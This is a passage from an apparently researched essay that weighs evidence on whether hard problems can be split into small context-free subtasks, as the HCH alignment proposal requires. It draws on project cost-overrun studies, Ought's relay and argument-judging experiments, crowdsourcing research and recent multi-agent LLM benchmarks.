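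Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked that choice, among others, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They were criticizing a 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues on 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, which is the source of the claim that nine out of ten transport projects go over budget. Forster (2018) reports both sides of the dispute in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that the sample was unrepresentative and that it made no sense to compare projects across 20 countries and most of a century. They cited an analysis of 836 Australian transport projects, 66% of which came in on or under budget.

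Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said from the beginning that the sample was unrepresentative, and that they expected projects in general to do worse. Organisations that keep good records are probably better managed, and keeping track of costs may itself improve performance. Managers of disastrous projects also have a reason to withhold their figures, and those who share figures can choose flattering ones. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, because the people who supply the data often insist on confidentiality.

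The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimation, while Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui give more weight to complexity and to changes in what a project must deliver. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the optimism explanation comes from flawed methods. HCH workers with a shared goal would have no reason to understate a cost to win funding. But if the copied person is an optimist, every worker will be too, and copying people doesn't make a problem simpler.

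### A few enormous overruns

An average cost overrun can hide a few very large ones. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. Ten projects would have the same median and mean if nine were on budget and the tenth cost nine times its estimate.

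The largest overruns followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the study's fitted curve implies that the share costing more than x times the estimate is

(x/2)^−1.3.

About 41% of these projects therefore cost more than four times their estimate, and about 12% cost more than ten times. At the extreme end, actual overruns were worse than the curve predicts. One small project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

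Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way parts of a system depend on each other. They tested this with a simulated project of 300 parts, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half the parts had no connections to others, most of the rest affected between one and five, one affected 25, and one affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random part went over budget by a random amount. Every part connected to it then went over by the same amount, and so did the parts connected to those.

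Suppose a project has a budget of 300 units and its first part costs an extra 30. If nothing depends on that part, the project runs 10% over budget. If 75 other parts depend on it and the overrun spreads no further, the extra cost is 76 × 30 = 2,280 units, and the project costs 8.6 times its budget. The simulated overruns also approximately followed a power law. Dependencies could therefore produce this pattern, but the simulation doesn't show that they caused it in real projects, because the researchers had no data on how overruns spread there. The researchers also assumed that an overrun passed in full from one part to the next.

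If they are right, the number of parts in a problem matters less than whether many parts rely on the same one. HCH could easily use fresh copies to replace 75 bad answers, but someone would first have to find out which 75 workers had relied on the mistake. In strict HCH, those workers no longer exist and there is no record of which ones relied on it.

The study has its own survivorship problem, so the true record is probably worse than it reports. It leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom keep final figures for them. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to provide data, though some of those supplied data on their clients' projects, and US government agencies supplied about half the total.

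### The Standish Group's failure stories

A sample can also contain too many failures. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average cost overrun of 189% in *CHAOS*, its 1994 report on software projects. Robert Glass noted in *Communications of the ACM* that most academic papers and experts who spoke of a software crisis relied on this one study.

In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found three inconsistent descriptions of Standish's 189% figure. In one, projects overran their estimates by 189%. In another, they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. The third included cancelled projects, with no explanation of how to calculate an overrun for an unfinished project. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had chosen the projects, it replied that explaining this would be like giving away its business for free.

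Jørgensen and Moløkken found that a later edition of Standish's report described asking a random sample of executives "to share failure stories". If Standish collected its data this way, its average overrun is weak evidence about ordinary projects. Three other surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Standish's average fell from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998, and Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that the industry had improved so much in two years.

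Even without the Standish figures, software projects often go over their estimates. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60–80% of projects took more work or time than planned, with average overruns of 30–40%. The Standish Group later reported better results in *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2011), where 37% of projects were successful, meaning on time, on budget and with all the required features.

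### Is a missed budget a failure?

Most of these figures measure how well people predicted a project's cost and duration, not whether they solved the problem. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business, but it works. The Boeing 787 was more than three years late, but airlines fly it every day. If the question is whether a divided workforce can design an airliner, the 787 should count as a success, even though it missed Flyvbjerg's first two targets.

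A project can also solve its technical problem and still not be worth doing. The Channel Tunnel carries trains between Britain and France, but Flyvbjerg's Cato Institute article quotes an evaluation that found the British economy would have been better off without it.

Overruns still matter for HCH because they show how often people misjudge the size of a task, and an HCH worker has to make the same kind of judgement when dividing a question. If a subquestion turns out to be ten times larger than expected, the worker who receives it can delegate most of it, and ideal HCH has no budget to exceed. But unlike the telescope's builders, who could ask for more years, a worker in HCH can't ask for more than fifteen minutes.

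Business survival is an even less direct measure. About half of new US business establishments last five years and about a third last ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But most new businesses are small, so these figures mainly describe shops and restaurants, not large coordinated efforts. A business may also close because its owner retires, and one that stays open for decades may never have faced a hard problem.

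These records don't show that groups do worse than individuals, because nobody keeps a comparable database of people who tried to solve hard problems alone. Individual failures are harder to count than those of public projects, since someone who gives up on a proof after ten years may never tell anyone. Groups also take on tasks that few individuals attempt, such as building nuclear power plants. A fair comparison would require giving similar problems to groups and individuals and recording every attempt.

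### Choosing problems that divide

Even a complete record of attempts would leave out the problems that institutions avoided because they didn't know how to divide them. Institutions can also redefine a problem after they have started. A software company that can't work out how to build a feature can drop it and still announce a successful release.

Suppose there are 1,000 hard problems, and 300 of them divide well. Large groups solve 80% of the problems that divide well and 10% of the others. If they attempt 250 that divide well and 50 that don't, they solve 200 + 5 = 205 out of 300, or 68%. If they had to attempt all 1,000, they would solve 240 + 70 = 310, or 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show that groups can solve most of the problems they choose even though most problems are too hard for them.

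HCH would have less choice. If its job is to judge an AI system's proposed actions, it has to judge whatever the system proposes. A worker could reply that a question is too hard to divide, which would be better than giving a wrong answer but would still leave the question unanswered. Redefining the question would be worse. A worker who can't tell whether a drug is safe might report that it passed three standard tests, and the worker above might treat this as an answer to the original question.

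Firms also turn down problems for reasons unrelated to how well those problems divide. Work on a treatment for a rare disease may be easy to split among laboratories, but the treatment may have too few buyers to pay for it. So we can't assume that the problems firms avoid are indivisible. Governments sometimes have less choice than firms about which problems to take on, especially in a war or an epidemic, which makes their record better evidence for HCH. But even the Manhattan Project went ahead partly because physicists had come to believe that a bomb was feasible.

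### What survives the bias

The failure of other large projects doesn't refute the claim that some hard problems can be divided, because de Prony's computers did fill in the tables. But the claim is about people working in their own institutions, whose conditions were seldom as restrictive as HCH's.

Lists of successful institutions give almost no support to the claim that most hard problems can be divided. Supporting it would require a sample of problems chosen without regard to how well they divide, and a record of what happened to each. Flyvbjerg's database is far better than a list of successes because it includes projects that went badly, but it covers only projects that somebody decided to build, so it isn't such a sample either.

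The bias matters when we use finished projects to judge whether every subproblem of a new hard problem can be divided. Suppose 1,000 projects each have 100 subproblems, as in the earlier example, and each subproblem has a 99% chance of dividing well. About 366 projects will succeed, and all 36,600 of their subproblems will have divided well. Someone who studied only these successes would find no exceptions and might expect the next project to succeed too, but its chance would still be 37%.

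## What happens when people or AI agents work without shared context?

Researchers can avoid much of the bias in the record of human institutions by running experiments. They can choose the problems in advance, limit what each worker sees, and count failures as well as successes. Ought ran experiments like this with people in 2018. Since 2025, other researchers have run similar tests with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as web search, and acts on what it finds.

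### Ought's programming relay

From September to November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles in ten-minute turns. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291 ways, too many to list by hand, so the solver has to find a rule for counting them and turn it into code.

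The first player received the problem, made notes in a shared document and started writing a program. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked a combined 48 hours, and solved four. Ought thought that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, one person could have solved 32 problems in that time.

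This comparison is too harsh on the relays, because many of them stopped early. The 48 hours average 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had at most five players, or 50 minutes of work. Someone working alone would also have failed to solve some of the problems in that time.

The longest relay had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. The players had to count pandigital step numbers, in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program marked the first digit of each number as missing. A program with this bug would reject 9876543210 because the 9 appears only at the start. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Every player could see the line, but they had to understand a long program to recognise the mistake, and Ought thought ten minutes per player was too short for this.

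Other relays went better. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and found the answer. On another problem, after 13 attempts, players had an answer that was off by only about 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

Players also found ways to help whoever came next. They labelled their notes, crossed out ideas that had failed and listed the next steps. One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes listed a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, so it is a self-contained subtask. But an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that the solution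 needed the test.

### How much did the relay show?

A participant described the relay to Wentworth as a failure. Players spent their turns catching up and repeated others' work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that people had utterly failed to divide the problems, as he would have expected from watching real companies. Ought's records only partly support this account, since the players on Prize Strings did build on earlier work.

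Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles than the usual way of working. It said "probably" because it had not compared the two rigorously. Players might have improved with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the trouble.

Before anyone played, Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long on one hard problem as he would need alone. That would be over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, and even then he thought the relay would succeed only if an expert happened to solve the problem in one turn. He expected explanations to be difficult even between two copies of himself. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, and he later said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes.

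Doubling the length of a turn more than doubles the time for new work, because a player has to read the notes first. If absorbing the notes takes eight minutes, a player with ten minutes has two left for new work, while a player with 30 minutes has 22, or 11 times as many. An HCH worker with 15 minutes and the same notes would have seven.

The relay was harder than HCH in some ways, because its players were different people, not copies of one person, and they could not ask a helper anything. But each player saw the original problem and everything earlier players had written, which a worker in strict HCH would not. The relay also tested a single line of workers, so it provides little evidence about how a branching tree of workers would perform.

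Another experiment with chains of people had a more encouraging result. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019), people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had a few tries and passed some results to the next. The wheels got faster along the chain, although people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. Passing on a theory of how the wheel worked could even make the next person do worse, perhaps because they experimented less.

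So a chain of people can improve something that none of them understands, as long as each can measure whether a change helped. Players in the relay couldn't measure this, because Project Euler only checks whether the final answer is right and gives no score to a half-written program with a bug in it.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought also tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with several smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to undermine each step.

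The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Others saw one of the smaller claims and its quotations. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. For comparison, some judges saw the main claim alone, or the main claim with quotations but without the smaller claims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
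|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Argument in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The stepwise method was more accurate and accepted only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. The researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on this choice. Two other settings for the stepwise method gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The experiment also couldn't show that separate steps worked better than quotations alone.

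Some of the mistakes came directly from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which someone who saw nothing else could easily take to mean teenagers. Several passages in the review showed that they were older, including one that mentioned a college graduate among them. But a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters, while the evidence was spread across a review that could be as long as 5,000.

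Judges also tended not to notice when evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined in detail. In one, the smaller claims established that a reviewer was excited about a banned film spreading around the world and that the film made political statements, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert knew this but couldn't point it out, because no quotation showed it directly.

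Ought expected larger trees to help with some of these problems, because they allow longer arguments. For example, a reviewer can show that they liked a film by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without praising it in any single sentence. A longer argument could explain how the descriptions together convey praise. But it would also have more steps, and each step has to pass a check.

The people who divided the arguments knew the whole review, just as Blanch knew the whole calculation when she wrote worksheets for her human computers. They also chose claims they thought would suit the method. The experiment therefore tested how well people can make small judgements after an expert has divided up the problem, which is the easier half of what HCH would need.

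### Why fixed workflows fail at complex work

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many people do small pieces of work online, have more experience of dividing tasks among strangers. Some of their findings favour HCH. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues described CrowdForge, a system for writing short encyclopedia articles. One worker wrote an outline, others each collected facts for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the resulting articles higher than those written by single workers, and about as high as those in the Simple English Wikipedia.

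An article of this kind is easy to divide because the section on a city's history need not depend on the section on its transport. Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied harder work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 workers in six online teams building websites. Each team had a workflow, which set out the tasks and their order in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers argued that complex work always requires such changes, so this may be a basic limit on what fixed workflows can do.

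Suppose a designer puts an interactive map on a page, and a programmer later finds that the mapping service is too expensive. The programmer should go back to the designer, but a plan that runs from design to programming to testing has no step for this. The programmer may instead replace the map with a list that doesn't suit the page.

HCH escapes part of this objection because it has no fixed plan. If the programmer's answer mentions the cost of the map, the worker above can ask for another design, but only this worker can respond, and has little time. Retelny and some of her colleagues later built what they called flash organizations, in which online workers had roles and a hierarchy that they could change as the work went on. These teams designed an app and a card game, among other projects, but their members could talk to each other and stayed for weeks.

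In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner knows what a contract is supposed to achieve and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract than the two of them together. The ordinary owner doesn't know which wishes have legal consequences, so doesn't mention them, and the lawyer doesn't know to ask. The workers in HCH are copies of one person, so they would all know the same law, but in strict HCH only the worker who asks a question knows what the answer is for.

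A commenter replied that such examples may be better evidence about how slowly two human brains communicate than about dividing work in general. AI agents can exchange a hundred pages in seconds, so they provide a way to test this.

### Why teams of AI agents fail

By 2022 Ought had itself moved in this direction and released software for building programs from many small calls to language models. Other developers built systems that gave agents different jobs, such as programmer and tester. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied seven of these systems on more than 200 tasks and noted that teams of agents often did barely better than a single agent on popular tests.

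"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" sorts failures into 14 types in three broad groups: poor instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking. In one case, an agent had read that the login username was a phone number but didn't tell the agent directing it, and the login kept failing. In another, a system wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

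Both failures resemble human ones. The physicists who visited laser laboratories missed details that nobody thought to mention, and the tests of the 787's battery left out what mattered most. In these AI systems, the developers had chosen how to divide the work, and each agent saw its own instructions and the messages it received. Someone could have checked the answers by logging in or playing a game of chess, but the systems didn't do so.

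*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Letting agents criticise each other did not reliably fix this. In a second case, pressure to agree made the group drop a correct minority view.

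These examples show how teams go wrong, but one agent working alone might also forget to test a chess program. To find out whether dividing the work helps, researchers have to give the same tasks to single agents.

### One agent or several?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried one agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and instructions. In the kind of team most like HCH, an orchestrator divided the task and sent the parts to other agents, which could not talk to each other. In other teams the agents talked among themselves, or worked separately until a final step put their answers together without comparing them. The average success rates were:

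| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best team of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Teams did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at planning. On the other tasks, the best team did about as well as one agent. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, since each arrangement was tested on only 20 of the software and administration tasks with each model.

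The financial tasks were easy to divide. To study a merger, one agent could read the news and regulators' views, another could read the company's filings, and a third could look at the effect on its operations. An agent working alone did these searches one after another and did not get far enough with any of them.

The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, in which players combine materials to make objects. A single agent took three turns to make a wall from a stone called diorite. It looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but any agent could see both immediately, so only the third agent's work was necessary. In longer tasks, each step also changes what materials are left, so an agent has to know what has already happened.

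An orchestrator made things worse here by dividing a task that was better left whole. HCH workers would also have to avoid this mistake.

Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The software and planning results fit this rule, but the office tasks don't, since one agent succeeded at 63% and the best team still did slightly better. Their full formula identified the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in actual success rates.

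Teams of agents got only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks wrong as a single agent did. The paper also reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately and by 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator, but these factors estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures.

How much of this applies to HCH depends on the step limit. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of total steps, so each team member had fewer. They think planning suffered because agents used most of their steps to keep track of the game and had few left for messages. Ideal HCH has no fixed total to divide, since it can always add workers. But it does limit each worker, while the single agents that planned so well could remember every move they had made.

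Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search at the same time. It didn't try to give the team and the single agent equal budgets. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's finding that a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

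Finding the directors of several companies is a task especially well suited to HCH, because someone can find one company's directors without knowing anything about the others, and can check the answer against that company's website.

Such a team also uses about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, according to ZenML, a software company that has summarised Anthropic's account. Willison quotes a figure of about four times for a single agent, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. ZenML adds that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. The gain may therefore come mostly from reading more, and a single agent might have caught up if it had used as many tokens.

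This makes the result less impressive for a company that pays for every token. It is less of a problem for HCH, which needs a way to turn more labour into better answers, because dividing the question provided one here. But Anthropic also says that such teams are a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend on each other a lot, such as most programming.

### A puzzle with a million steps

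The most extreme division of work so far is probably in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

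Each call gave a language model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returned a single move. The system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Voting made this possible, since even one error in a thousand moves would otherwise have meant about a thousand errors.

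This is good evidence that workers with no memory and almost no context can carry out a very long task. Each call needed only the position and the last move, just as de Prony's computers needed only the last row of numbers. But again the people who set up the task already knew how to divide it, and they put the rule for solving the puzzle in every question, so no worker had to discover it. Each position also had one correct next move, which suits voting.

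Wentworth complained in 2022 that the successful papers on dividing problems chose tasks that were easy to divide and specified the division by hand. The million-step result also fits this description, although it shows the method can go much further than he might have expected.

Recursive language models let the model decide more of how a task is divided. In the version that Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab described in 2025, a long text is stored in a programming environment. The top model writes code to look at parts of the text and send selected parts to further model calls, instead of reading the text directly. Suppose someone wants to know how many of 5,000 customer questions are complaints. The top model can send out the questions in batches of 100, get 50 counts back and add them with a line of code.

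This is close to strong HCH, in which a worker can hold a reference to a list without reading it. The experiments mostly used a single level of delegation, so they didn't show what would happen in a deep tree. Still, on a hard set of questions about long texts, GPT-5-mini using this method gave more than twice as many correct answers as the larger GPT-5 did when it read the whole text at once. The researchers could score both models because they knew the right answers, but the model at the top had to rely on the counts it received.

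The questions in this test were still suited to being divided up, because whether one customer is complaining doesn't depend on what the other 4,999 wrote. A question such as "Which of these customers are describing the same fault?" would be harder, because two descriptions of one fault may end up in different batches. The top model could write code to compare every pair, but 5,000 items have about 12.5 million pairs. Ideal HCH could make that many comparisons, as with the parts of a product, but a real system would need a more efficient method.

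### Porting a program and doing research

Two cases from July 2026 show how important it is to have something to check the work against. In the first, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun to another programming language. Anthropic's warning about programming doesn't apply well to a port, because the old program is already divided into parts, and each part shows what its replacement should do. An agent can translate one function without knowing why the program needs it, then run both versions on the same input and compare the results.

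Sumner also knew Bun well before any agent started, and the agents could reuse the original design and its interfaces, which had taken people years. The port is therefore evidence that agents can do large amounts of work divided among them, much like the firms that made disk drives for the System/360, but not that they could have designed Bun this way.

The second case had no old version to compare with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. An agent can test whether its code runs, but not whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

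The study tested whether agents can do open-ended research and did not compare divided work with undivided work, so its result should not be counted as a failure of division. The result suggests that the agents lacked some of the judgement that the papers' authors had. If so, HCH could avoid the problem by copying one of those authors, as long as that author could still judge well when working for 15 minutes on a small part of the project.

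### Do stronger agents still need to divide the work?

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the advantage of teams over single agents shrinks as models get better, and that the best models working alone often beat teams. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested are from 2025, so today's single agents would probably pass the 45% mark on more of the tasks.

Agents can also take in more at once. Some models have a context window (the amount of text they can work with at one time) of a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much, which is the whole working time of 200 HCH workers. An agent with such a window could read a whole textbook and still have room for its notes, so nobody would have to divide the book among 60 workers and hope that each recognised what mattered.

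But an agent may use a text poorly even when the text fits in its context window. In the test of recursive language models, the texts were short enough for GPT-5 to read whole, yet the smaller model did better by dividing them. Dividing a text can therefore help even when it isn't necessary, at least when the task consists of many similar judgements.

If each worker in a tree could read for 50 hours, the tree would need far fewer subquestions, and its workers could understand much more of the problem. It would also be less like strict HCH and more like a firm. Developers who don't train agents on examples of people at work can ignore the 15-minute limit, but then they can't assume that the agent reasons as a trustworthy person would.

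People may still want to divide the work of checking what an agent produces. A person with an afternoon can't follow all of a design that took an agent the equivalent of several months, and may have to rely on many people or models who each examine a small part. Ought's experiment with film reviews was a small test of this, and its judges rejected most of the true claims even though the whole text was only about a page long.
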